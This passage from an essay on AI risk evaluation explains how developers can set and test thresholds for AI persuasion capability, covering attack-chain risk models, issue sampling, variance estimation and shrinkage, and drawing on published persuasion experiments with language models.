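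Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Estimating how the steps depend on each other is laborious, since five steps form ten pairs and ten steps form 45. Jackson and colleagues suggest that threshold decisions may need cautious, upper-bound estimates. The success rate at the hardest step is one such estimate, and it is easy to obtain.

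The success rates must describe the attacker and the model together, because a model's failure at a step gives no protection if the attacker can already do that step without help. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) therefore concentrates on bottlenecks, the stages that hold attackers back. It assembles a set of typical attack chains, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the framework counts a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack, and measures how much AI reduces the resources that step requires.

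A low chance of success per attempt is reassuring only if there are few attempts. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the resulting harm. If 20 attackers each make five attempts a year, a success rate of 0.066 would produce between six and seven successful attacks a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method and separates three effects of AI: a higher chance of success, more attacks, and attacks on larger or better-defended victims. A threshold based only on the success rate would miss the other two. Attackers can also sometimes repeat a single step. Ten independent tries at a step with a success rate of 0.1 give a 65% chance of getting past it, so the step is a real barrier only if each try takes substantial resources or a failure exposes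 the attacker.

In some pathways, an attacker chooses a topic and then has to complete a series of steps. A persuasion campaign has to reach people, keep them talking, change their minds and get them to act. Suppose model B's effect is 2 pp on issue 3 and 27 pp on issue 9, but 20% of the people contacted will finish a conversation about issue 3 and only 1% will finish one about issue 9. If the model has no effect on those who leave early, the average effect on everyone contacted is 0.4 pp for issue 3 and 0.27 pp for issue 9. The attacker would do better with issue 3, even though the model is far more persuasive on issue 9.

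### Whether the strongest topic overstates the danger

The rule for attackers assumes that they can choose their topic, but an election largely fixes the topics. A campaign to defeat a particular candidate gains little from changing people's minds about an unrelated planning rule. People may also be easiest to persuade about things they hardly care about. If so, the largest effect in a long list of issues would often be on a question with no consequences, and a threshold based on it would restrict models for no good reason.

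Experiments by Lin and colleagues offer some support for this view. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that conversations before the 2024 US presidential election moved support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by about 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. A similar conversation about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had an effect in double figures. Kalla and Broockman found a similar contrast in ordinary campaigning, which changes minds more readily when voters have no party label to guide them, as in primaries and votes on ballot measures.

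The pattern has exceptions. Smithsonian Magazine gives an average shift of ten points for the same team's experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, which were prominent events. The Massachusetts result came from only about 500 people, according to Scientific American, and concerned a policy rather than a candidate, so the importance of the question may not explain the difference. Psychologists have also become less sure of the general principle. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since the 1990s, reports that scholars have revised the traditional view that virtually all persuasion techniques work better on weak attitudes.

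Even if people are easier to persuade about obscure questions, some of those questions have serious consequences. Few voters may have a firm opinion about how their country appoints judges, but a referendum on it could affect the courts for decades. A referee in the *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) made a related point about the experiments by Lin and colleagues, which let participants discuss the policies they cared about most. The referee wrote that an issue people may not have strong opinions about "may none-the-less influence the vote outcome".

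A developer can take account of both arguments by looking for the issue on which an attacker could do the most harm,

max_k n_k s_k f(θ_k),

rather than the one with the highest effect. Suppose that two issues have the same exposure and that harm is proportional to the effect. A trivial question with an effect of 27 pp and a severity of 1 scores 27, while an election with an effect of 3 pp and a severity of 20 scores 60. The election is the greater danger, although the model is nine times as persuasive on the trivial question. A referendum on the courts with an effect of 15 pp and a severity of 10 would score 150 and exceed both.

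An election's fixed topics are also less reassuring for a developer than for voters, because the developer sets a threshold before knowing which votes will take place while the model is in use. If each important vote were equally likely to concern any of the ten issues in the example, the chance that at least one of five votes would concern issue 9 or 10 would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An attacker with interests in several countries can also wait for a favourable vote. The highest harm on any plausible issue is therefore a reasonable basis for a threshold on deliberate manipulation, provided the list of issues includes only those with real consequences.

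### Why the cells need fixing in advance

The more finely a developer divides the data, the more likely the worst result is to look alarming. Ten issues, four countries and six age groups make 240 cells, such as one issue in one country among people over 65. Some of these cells will look dangerous by chance, as happened with model A. For a similar reason, a referee asked Lin and colleagues to correct for multiple testing, because their study examined several outcomes. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop had similar doubts about very detailed risk models, which can give "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor.

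The problem also arises in machine learning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a system designed to withstand implausible worst cases becomes too pessimistic, and that one group with unusually noisy data can distort training. Researchers limit the problem by restricting what counts as a group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* uses groups defined before training, and Duchi and colleagues consider only subpopulations above a chosen size.

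For capability thresholds, the best defence is to choose the cells by severity before seeing any results. A developer might list national referendums, vaccination decisions and bank deposits, state which countries and groups each covers, and apply the threshold only to those cells. The number of comparisons then depends on how many serious harms the developer can describe, not on how many ways an analyst can divide the data. Koessler and colleagues also favour deciding in advance because companies have strong incentives to conclude afterwards that a risk is acceptable. A fixed list prevents a company from dismissing a bad result as one odd cell among hundreds, and prevents a critic from searching the data until a bad result turns up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the wording should be precise enough for different evaluators with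 the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model.

A minimum group size is less suitable here than in machine learning, because it would exclude groups as small as a country's central bankers, even though the severity of the potential harm is a reason to include them.

A fixed list will still miss dangers that nobody thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that if a risk model's scenarios cover only part of the possible harm, its total is a lower bound. A developer who finds an alarming result in a cell outside the list should therefore test that cell again with new participants. If the effect appears again and the potential harm is serious, the developer should add the cell to the list for the next model.

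## Choosing the issues to test and what persuasion studies found across them

A developer with a fixed list of dangerous issues, such as the questions in a coming referendum, can test every one of them. But harm spread over everyday use depends on the average effect across everything people discuss with a model. Nobody can test all of that, so the developer has to choose a sample of issues. Researchers also sample people, using a few thousand participants to represent the public, and a different sample of participants would give a slightly different result. A different sample of issues would also change the result, sometimes by more.

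### Issues as a sample

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised experimenters who tested a few words on many people and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics showed that new participants would probably respond to the same words in the same way, but not that anyone would respond that way to new words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) made a similar case in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* and showed how to account for the sampling of both participants and stimuli in one analysis. Yarkoni's *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) extends the argument to other things that experimenters hold constant, such as the task and the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) treats whole studies as a sample and allows their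 true effects to differ.

In a persuasion test, issues play the part of Clark's words. Suppose a model's true effects on different issues have a standard deviation of τ. A developer draws K issues at random and spreads the participants evenly over them, with n people in total talking to the model and another n in the comparison condition. The squared standard error of the estimated average effect is

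SE² = τ²/K + 2σ²/n.

Here σ (sigma) is the spread of final attitudes among people who started with the same attitude. The τ²/K term comes from chance in which issues are chosen, and the 2σ²/n term comes from chance in which people are chosen. The second term does not depend on K because spreading the same number of people over more issues makes each issue's estimate noisier but gives the developer more estimates to average, and these two effects cancel out.

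The earlier ten-issue example used a standard deviation of 25 points for attitudes. If starting and final attitudes correlate at 0.75, adjusting for the starting attitude reduces this to 25 × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 16.5 points. The table uses that figure and assumes τ is 3 pp.

| Issues tested | Standard error with 1,000 people per group | With 10,000 per group | With unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
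| 2 | 2.2 pp | 2.1 pp | 2.1 pp |
| 10 | 1.2 pp | 1.0 pp | 0.9 pp |
| 20 | 1.0 pp | 0.7 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 100 | 0.8 pp | 0.4 pp | 0.3 pp |
| 700 | 0.7 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.1 pp |

A developer who tests two issues with 1,000 people per group gains almost no precision by recruiting ten times as many people. Testing a hundred issues with 1,000 people per group cuts the standard error by nearly two-thirds. If the estimated average is 9 pp, the 95% confidence interval with 1,000 people per group runs from 4.6 to 13.4 pp for two issues and from 7.4 to 10.6 pp for a hundred. With a threshold of 10 pp, the two-issue test gives the developer little idea of which side the model is on.

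If the developer cares only about a fixed list of issues, the τ²/K part of the formula disappears, because the test covers all of them. The formula also applies only to the average effect, not to the effect on the strongest issue. If 1,000 people per group are spread across a hundred issues, each issue gets ten people per group and its estimate has a standard error of 7.4 pp, which is far too large to show whether that issue is dangerous. A developer who worries about both everyday harm and deliberate attacks therefore needs a broad test with few people per issue and a narrow one with many.

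Finally, the formula assumes a random draw, and researchers rarely have a complete list of issues to draw from.

### Who chose the issues

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to a broad sample of issues, testing 19 models on 707 British policy positions. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. The researchers began with ten positions from YouGov polls, chosen to cover different policy areas, balance left and right, and have moderate public support so that opinions had room to change.

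For the other 697, they collected 611 topics from YouGov's website and had GPT-4o remove any that were irrelevant to current British politics, too specific to Britain or about named individuals, which left 384. They also listed 15 main areas of political debate. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative positions on each, which made another 360. The researchers then removed positions that were unclear, irrelevant, inappropriate or awkwardly worded.

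With 700 issues, chance in which ones were selected hardly affects the average effect of 9.4 pp, but the kind of issue on the list does. The average applies to policy questions that would also make sense outside Britain. The list leaves out the character of party leaders, and a list of policies is unlikely to include private decisions such as whether to move savings out of a bank. GPT-4o also wrote nearly half of the candidate positions and was one of the models that argued for them, so the list may over-represent positions that language models can easily defend.

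The published results mainly compare models, prompts and training methods, each averaged over many issues, so finding out how much the issues differ requires reanalysing the data. The experiments collected an average of about 109 responses per issue.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and had them vote for the ten British policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The debaters then had eight hours of paid preparation on average and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI models still beat them by 4.6 percentage points (pp). The models' effect was almost 14 pp when compared with a chat about something non-political.

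Using issues on which the debaters expect to do well makes the comparison a demanding test of whether AI can beat people. These issues are less suitable for estimating how persuasive AI is in general, because they may suit an AI model too.

This study's statistical analysis illustrates Clark's point. It treats the persuaders and the people they talked to as samples from larger groups, but it treats the ten issues as fixed. The confidence interval for the AI models' lead over the debaters, 3.1 to 6.1 pp, therefore applies only to those ten issues. If the lead's true standard deviation across issues were 2 pp, an interval meant to generalize to other issues of the same kind would run from about 2.7 to 6.5 pp, which would still put the AI models ahead.

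Leaving out each issue in turn shows how much a result depends on any one of them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* did this with eight real petitions. In its first study, talking to AI led people to click a screen slightly more often to earn money for a charity, but this effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. In the second study, AI raised the share of people who signed their petition by 19.7 percentage points, and this result did not depend on any single petition.

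### How much the effects differ

The earlier contrast between the US presidential race and the Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They had models argue for one side with some voters and for the other side with the rest, then measured how far apart the two groups ended up on a 100-point scale. The gap was 2.9 points in the presidential race, about 10 in the Canadian and Polish elections, and 22.7 on the Massachusetts measure.

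If both sides were equally persuasive, each would account for about half the gap. Chance cannot explain the difference between psychedelics and the presidential race, because even the lower end of the Massachusetts confidence interval is 17 points. But part of the difference comes from who is in the samples, since the Massachusetts figure covers only the 193 people without a strong opinion, while the election figures include committed supporters of each candidate.

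The same 193 people also gave their views on related questions. The gap was 8.9 points on legalising drugs in general but only 2.6 points on cannabis, and the cannabis gap could be due to chance. A single result for "drug policy" would therefore be misleading. The conversations were not about cannabis, so the small gap does not show that people are hard to persuade about it.

In Canada and Poland, many of the conversations concerned whichever policy the participant considered most important. Lin and colleagues report in their supplement that the effects varied by policy. This is limited evidence that the topic itself made the difference, because the researchers did the analysis after the experiment and participants had picked the policies themselves. If conversations about health worked better than those about immigration, the reason may be that people who care most about health are easier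 to persuade.

Some of the groups were also small, since the researchers merged only topics with fewer than 30 participants. With 30 people split evenly between two conditions, the standard error is about 6 pp, using the same σ as before. The outcome was support for a candidate, so the analysis measures which topics win votes, not how far people changed their minds about the policies.

For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. On average, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. The averages were also similar in the first of the four experiments, but 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved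 by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

The effects also varied by conspiracy theory. The swing, or the difference between the results of arguing for a theory and arguing against it, ranged from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested only two issues rather than a broad sample, in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side, so a point in their results is one person in a hundred rather than one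 step on an attitude scale. In the first experiment, the models argued for the immigration policy and against the minimum wage rise.

| Persuader | Immigration | Minimum wage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 6.1 |
| Human campaign advert | 13.5 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

The human figure for the minimum wage comes from an earlier study, which Chen and colleagues reweighted to match their own participants. The difference between the columns is similar for every model and for the human adverts, which suggests that the issues and the audience explain it more than AI does.

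The difference between topics may not come from the topics themselves, because the models argued a liberal position on immigration and a conservative one on wages. In the second experiment, models argued against whatever view each participant already held. Averaged over both directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 19.3 points on immigration and 16.7 on the minimum wage, so the difference between topics was much smaller. But the standard error was 12.1 points for immigration and only 1.4 for the minimum wage. The immigration figure combines just two estimates, one for each direction, and when two estimates are far apart, the method gives a standard error of about half the distance between them. Claude's effects in the two directions must therefore have been about 24 points apart.

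On immigration, the direction of the argument mattered far more than the choice between the two topics. A developer who tests "immigration" by arguing only one side could get a result several times higher or lower than for the other side. A sensible test item is a single position, such as "illegal immigrants should pay the lower fees", with the opposite position tested separately. Different people heard each side, so differences between the participants may account for some of the 24 points.

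### Evidence from human campaigns

Research on ordinary campaigning gives a reason to expect smaller differences. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with adverts from the 2016 US presidential election. The adverts had little effect, whatever the message, sponsor, audience or circumstances. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed an archive of campaigns' own tests and found modest variation between adverts, though enough to make testing worthwhile for campaigns.

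How far this applies to AI depends on whether the spread grows with the average. If adverts have an average effect of 1 pp and a spread of 0.3 pp, and the spread grows in proportion to the average, AI conversations with an average effect of 9 pp would have a spread of 2.7 pp. That is close to the 3 pp assumed in the formula, and large enough to put some issues above a threshold and others below it. Coppock and co-authors also compared adverts about the same few presidential candidates, and sampled messages and moments in a campaign much more widely than issues.

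### Why people move more on some issues

If developers knew why people are easier to persuade on some issues than others, they could predict which issues are dangerous instead of searching for them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none is well established.

People may have more room to move toward a position on some issues than on others. If average agreement is already 90 out of 100, no model can raise it by more than 10 points. Lin and colleagues found such a ceiling when they asked Americans how likely they were to vote. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris model ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Trump model. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points.

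Differences in starting opinions can make a model's average effect vary by issue even if its arguments are equally good on all of them. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 pp overall but 15.2 pp among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. Suppose that on every issue a model moves opponents by 15 pp and everyone else by 5 pp. Its average effect will be 7 pp on an issue with 20% opponents and 12 pp on one with 70%. In that case, an opinion poll would be enough to predict which issues have the largest average effects, and a test restricted to issues with moderate support, like the first ten in those experiments, would underestimate how much the effect varies across issues.

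The distance people could move on the scale cannot explain all the differences in persuasion. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure about their chosen theory, and whose average starting belief was near the middle of the scale, but still found twice as large a swing for one theory as for another. In Massachusetts, strong opponents of legal psychedelics became 14.8 points more favourable after talking to a model, while strong supporters became only 5.6 points less favourable, even though both groups could have moved across most of the scale. With 99 opponents and 209 supporters, however, the confidence intervals overlap.

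The pattern may also reverse when the harm depends on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while behaviour changed mostly among those who did. An attacker who wants signatures or crowds might therefore do best on an issue that many people support but have not acted on, even though a test of attitude change would show only a weak effect there.

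Prior knowledge may also matter, since a new fact should have more effect on someone who knows few. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Broockman and Kalla's finding that voters in the 2020 US presidential election were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. In Hackenburg and colleagues' own experiments, each additional factual claim was associated with an extra 0.3 percentage points of persuasion. The study with debaters supports this link between claims and persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted AI models to the length and speed of human messages, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

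Direct evidence that knowledge matters is modest. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points with people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points with people who knew more. This compares people within the same issues, and it measures the models' lead over humans rather than their own effect. Chen and colleagues found less support for the role of information. In their experiments, telling models to rely on facts and evidence had no overall advantage, and people did not change their minds more in conversations with more sources and numbers.

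Political parties may matter too, because people who know where their party stands may discount arguments for the other side. The small effect in the US presidential race fits this explanation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on economic misconceptions, also fits it, because it found that models were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased. But perceived bias in a model differs somewhat from disagreement between the parties on an issue.

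There is also evidence against this explanation. Candidates in Canada and Poland also had parties, but the effects there were more than three times as large as in the United States. American parties disagree about the minimum wage and immigration, but Chen and colleagues still found large effects on both issues. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, which found that partisans were just as receptive to persuasive messages when their party's leader took the opposite view.

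Finally, people may change their views more on questions of fact than on questions of value. The effects on belief in conspiracy theories were a little larger than the average effect for British policies, but Costello and colleagues chose undecided people. Facts also matter in disputes that are partly about values. When Lin and colleagues told their models not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the two groups of voters fell from about 10 points to 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland.

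Whether accurate facts favor one side of an issue may matter more for safeguards than for raw persuasiveness. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its effect in promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points. Its effect in arguing against them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, a drop that could be due to chance. Part of the larger fall came from the model sometimes arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The same instruction would probably do less on a question such as tax policy, where accurate facts can support both sides. A developer who tests this safeguard only on conspiracy theories could therefore overestimate how much it reduces persuasion on other issues.

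None of these experiments isolates a single cause, because issues that differ in familiarity also differ in partisanship and starting opinion. A researcher could change one factor at a time, for example by giving half the participants a neutral briefing before the conversation, or by telling half of them where their party stands. Until someone does this on many issues, developers would be wise to include familiar and unfamiliar issues, partisan and non-partisan ones, and issues with high and low initial support.

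### Why a stable ranking does not set a threshold

Chen and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order on both issues. In their second experiment, the order was identical: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3, then Grok 4. Four models can appear in 24 different orders, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A developer can compare models by testing them on a couple of issues, but can't assume the results hold for other issues when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

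To see why, split the effect of model m on issue k into three parts:

θ_mk = a_m + b_k + c_mk.

Here a_m is how persuasive the model is in general, b_k is how easily people's views on the issue shift, and c_mk is anything peculiar to that model on that issue. Subtracting one model's effect from another's on the same issue removes b_k. In the first experiment, two issues were enough to give a consistent picture of Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Grok 4, which was 3.6 points on immigration and 3.2 on the minimum wage.

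Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its whole effect, including b_k. If a developer had set the threshold at 17 points, all four models would have exceeded it on immigration and none would have reached it on the minimum wage. The developer therefore could not determine whether either Claude or Grok needs stronger safeguards just from knowing that Claude ranks first.

Model rankings are also less stable than the two issues suggest. In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model when instructed simply to persuade, with an effect of 20.4 points. When instructed to rely on information, it had an effect of 11.0 points, the lowest of the four. These estimates have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, but the drop is still large.

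In the study of conspiracy theories, the models' ranking depended on which side they argued. When the models promoted a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect (23.2 points), followed by Grok 4 (20.9) and Gemini 3 Pro (16.1). When they argued against one, the order reversed, with Gemini at 25.3, Grok at 18.5 and Claude at 17.1. When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and people who talked to it ended up believing them 14 points less. c_mk is therefore large here. A model's safeguards may apply to some topics and not to others, so a refusal on conspiracy theories is weak evidence of how the same model would behave on tax or immigration.

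Comparing models can still help show whether one crosses an absolute threshold, if another has already been tested on many issues. Suppose a reference model has an average effect of 9 pp over 700 issues, and a new model beats it by an average of 4 pp on 20 issues drawn at random from that list. The new model's average over the full list is then probably about 13 pp. If the lead varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 pp, using only 20 issues contributes about 0.4 pp to the standard error. A developer could run the expensive 700-issue test once and a much cheaper 20-issue test for each new model, while testing the issues with the most serious consequences separately.

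This works only if the reference model stays the same. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 percentage points and the March 2025 version had an effect of 11.8. A developer who named "GPT-4o" as the reference without specifying the version could have raised the threshold by about 3 points without noticing.

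## Separating real differences between issues from noise

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues covered about 700 issues and are the best available evidence on how much a model's effect varies from one issue to another. The researchers posted aggregated data and code, and an anonymous online reanalysis of the second and third experiments estimates a separate effect for each of 598 issues.

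| | 598 issue-level estimates |
|---|---|
| Mean | 7.44 pp |
| Standard deviation | 6.17 pp |
| Lowest and highest | −11.7 pp and +37.6 pp |
| Estimates below zero | 50 |
| Estimates above 15 pp | 54 |

The analysis takes these figures at face value. It concludes that the conversations backfired on about one issue in twelve and suggests reasons, such as the deep values behind people's views on the monarchy. A developer with a threshold of 15 percentage points who read the results the same way would conclude that AI had crossed it on 54 issues.

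Most of this spread is probably noise. The reanalysis includes any issue with at least 20 people who discussed it with a persuasive model and at least three people in the comparison condition. The highest estimate, for raising the inheritance tax threshold, compares 50 people with five. The second highest, 34.7 pp for compulsory digital literacy courses in secondary schools, compares 61 people with three. If one of those three had happened to lower their rating by 60 points the second time, that would have added 20 pp to the estimate.

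### Subtracting the noise

Each estimate is the true effect on that issue plus a sampling error. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects, their variances add up:

variance of the estimates = τ² + average sampling variance.

To find the between-issue spread τ, an analyst takes the variance of the estimates (6.17², or 38.1) and subtracts the variance that sampling error alone would produce.

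The sampling variance for one issue is

σ_T²/n_T + σ_C²/n_C,

where n_T people talked to the persuasive model and n_C were in the comparison condition, and σ_T and σ_C are the standard deviations of attitude change in the two groups. A typical issue had about 58 people in the first group and four in the second. According to the reanalysis, σ_T is usually 16 to 17 pp. It gives no figure for σ_C, so suppose for now that it is 10 pp. The sampling variance is then

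16.5²/58 + 10²/4 = 4.7 + 25 = 29.7.

Subtracting this from 38.1 leaves 8.4, so τ is √8.4, or about 2.9 pp. That is less than half the standard deviation of the estimates, and close to the 3 pp assumed earlier when calculating how many issues to test. If the true effects follow a bell curve with this spread, only about three of the 598 are below zero and about three are above 15 pp.

The comparison condition, which averaged four people per issue, accounts for 25 of the 29.7 units of sampling variance. These figures slightly understate the noise because group sizes varied. If one issue had three comparison participants and another had five, their contributions to the sampling variance would be 33.3 and 20, which average 26.7 rather than 25.

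### How much depends on the comparison group

The estimate of τ is very sensitive to the assumed value of σ_C.

| Assumed σ_C | Sampling variance | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 10.9 | 5.2 pp |
| 8 pp | 20.7 | 4.2 pp |
| 10 pp | 29.7 | 2.9 pp |
| 11 pp | 34.9 | 1.8 pp |
| 16.5 pp | 72.8 | No detectable spread |

If the value were 16.5 pp for both groups, sampling error alone would produce a variance of 72.8, almost twice what the reanalysis found. With 598 issues, chance could hardly explain such a gap, so the last row is better evidence that 16.5 pp is too high than that all issues have the same effect. A lower value also makes sense because people in the comparison condition chatted about subjects such as pets, phones or books before rating the same policy again, which gave most of them little reason to change their answer.

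The standard errors that Hackenburg and colleagues published offer a way to check the figure of 10 pp. In their third experiment, 974 people talked to Grok-3 and 2,686 to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers compared both groups with the same 1,052 people. The standard errors of the two effects were 0.58 and 0.43 pp. If attitudes varied equally after talking to either model, then

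σ_T²/974 + σ_C²/1,052 = 0.58²

σ_T²/2,686 + σ_C²/1,052 = 0.43².

Solving these equations gives a σ_T of about 15 pp and a σ_C of about 10 pp. The same calculation for the second experiment gives a σ_C a little under 10 pp. These estimates support the middle row of the table, although an error of 1 pp in σ_C would change τ by roughly 1 pp.

A better analysis would pool the comparison participants instead of relying on four per issue. Nobody tried to persuade them about the policy they rated, so their average change should be much the same on every issue, at least after adjusting for starting attitudes. An analyst could therefore estimate that change once, from all 2,467 comparison participants in the two experiments, and subtract it from the average change on each issue. The sampling variance would fall from about 30 to about 5. This would also test the calculation, because if τ is 2.9 pp,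 the new estimates should have a standard deviation of about 3.6 pp instead of 6.17 pp.

Another option is to add the 2,899 comparison participants from the second part of the first experiment, which also used the wider set of issues. That would roughly double the number of participants per issue.

Developers planning a new test can divide their participants more evenly between the model and the comparison condition. With 62 people per issue, assigning 38 to the model and 24 to the comparison condition gives a sampling variance of about 11, with no extra recruitment. Hackenburg and colleagues put most people in conversations with persuasive models, which made sense because they mainly wanted to compare models, prompts and training methods.

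The reanalysis also calls for caution because its mean of 7.44 pp is about 2 pp below the average the researchers reported. That gap is large relative to the standard error of the mean, which is 6.17/√598, or 0.25 pp, so the two calculations probably treat the data differently. The reanalysis is therefore more useful as an example of how to correct for noise than as a source of exact figures.

### Why the largest estimate is usually too large

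Even if AI had the same effect of 7.44 pp on all 598 issues, as model A did on its ten, chance would push the highest estimate to around 24 pp. When effects do differ, the issue with the highest estimate usually has both a fairly large true effect and a chance error that raised the estimate. If researchers tested that issue again with new people, the true effect would remain, but the estimate would probably be lower.

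Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the overall average:

shrunken estimate = average + B × (estimate − average), where B = τ²/(τ² + sampling variance).

B is the share of the estimate's distance from the average that is likely to be real. For a typical issue in the reanalysis it is 8.4/38.1, or 0.22, so the estimate for inheritance tax falls from 37.6 pp to

7.44 + 0.22 × (37.6 − 7.44) ≈ 14 pp.

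The correction also raises low estimates. The lowest, −11.7 pp for keeping the "triple lock" that guarantees increases in state pensions, becomes about +3 pp. The best guess is that the models persuaded people slightly on that issue, although the raw figure suggests that they moved opinion the other way.

An estimate based on more people needs less correction. The table shows how a result of 37.6 pp would be corrected for tests of different sizes.

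| People who talked to the model | People in the comparison condition | B | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 4 | 0.22 | 14 pp |
| 58 | 40 | 0.54 | 24 pp |
| 400 | 400 | 0.90 | 35 pp |

For inheritance tax, the actual groups contained 50 and 5 people, which would raise the shrunken estimate to about 15 pp. But attitude change among the 50 had a standard deviation of 33.8 pp, twice the usual figure, and using that value lowers the estimate to about 12 pp. The estimate also depends on τ, and would be about 29 pp if σ_C were 5 pp, which would make τ 5.2 pp.

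Shrinkage can also hide a real danger. The formula works best if true effects follow a bell curve, but four of the 598 estimates are above 30 pp, and a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would rarely produce even one. Perhaps a few comparison participants changed their ratings by a large amount for no obvious reason, which would greatly affect the estimates in groups of three to six. Or perhaps AI is exceptionally persuasive on a few issues, and shrinkage would pull those estimates down too far. A developer can find out by retesting the issues with the highest estimates. With 100 new people in each group, the standard error would be about 2 pp, or 3.5 pp if attitudes varied as much as they did on inheritance tax, which is precise enough to distinguish a true effect of 14 pp from one of 38 pp.

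*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* comes close to such a retest for its 60 issues, which had original estimates of 10.1 to 21.3 percentage points. When 509 new people discussed these issues with a newer model, support rose by 12.6 points on average, near the bottom of that range. This would be expected if luck had inflated many of the original estimates, especially since the retest used the most effective prompt from the original experiments. But the comparison isn't exact, because the retest measured support only before and after the conversation, with no control group that had an unrelated chat.

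In the same paper, telling people that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion cut its average effect to 6.3 points, and the shrunken estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues. This agreement is weak evidence that the warning works on every issue, because each issue had only about eight people with the warning and eight without. An unshrunken estimate of the warning's effect on one issue would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. Even if the warning reduced persuasion by the same 6.8 points on every issue, about 14 of the 60 unshrunken estimates would suggest that it increased persuasion. Shrinkage can turn all of these into estimated reductions.

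### Why averages for policy areas look alike

The reanalysis also groups the issues into 15 policy areas. Average effects range from 5.83 pp for healthcare to 8.60 pp for technology, with a standard deviation of 0.83 pp. A developer might conclude that the topic of a conversation hardly matters, or that testing one issue from each area is enough.

Neither conclusion follows, because averaging over the roughly 40 issues in each policy area removes most of the variation between issues, whether it is real or noise. Sorting the 598 issues into 15 groups at random would give group averages with a standard deviation of about 6.17/√40, or 0.98 percentage points. The averages for the actual policy areas vary slightly less than that, so there is no sign that the areas differ by more than chance.

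The author suggests that the effect on healthcare may be small because personal experience shapes people's views. But the gap between healthcare and technology is less than twice its standard error, even though it is the largest among the 105 possible pairs of areas. The smaller effect on healthcare may therefore be noise.

Fifteen averages are too few to prove that the areas are identical, and the data are compatible with a true spread of up to about 0.9 pp between areas. The averages also don't show that issues within an area are alike. If τ is 2.9 pp and the differences between areas are negligible, almost all the real variation is between issues in the same area. A developer who tests one health issue and one tax issue would then learn little about health or tax in general. Testing more issues would be better than making sure that every area has one.

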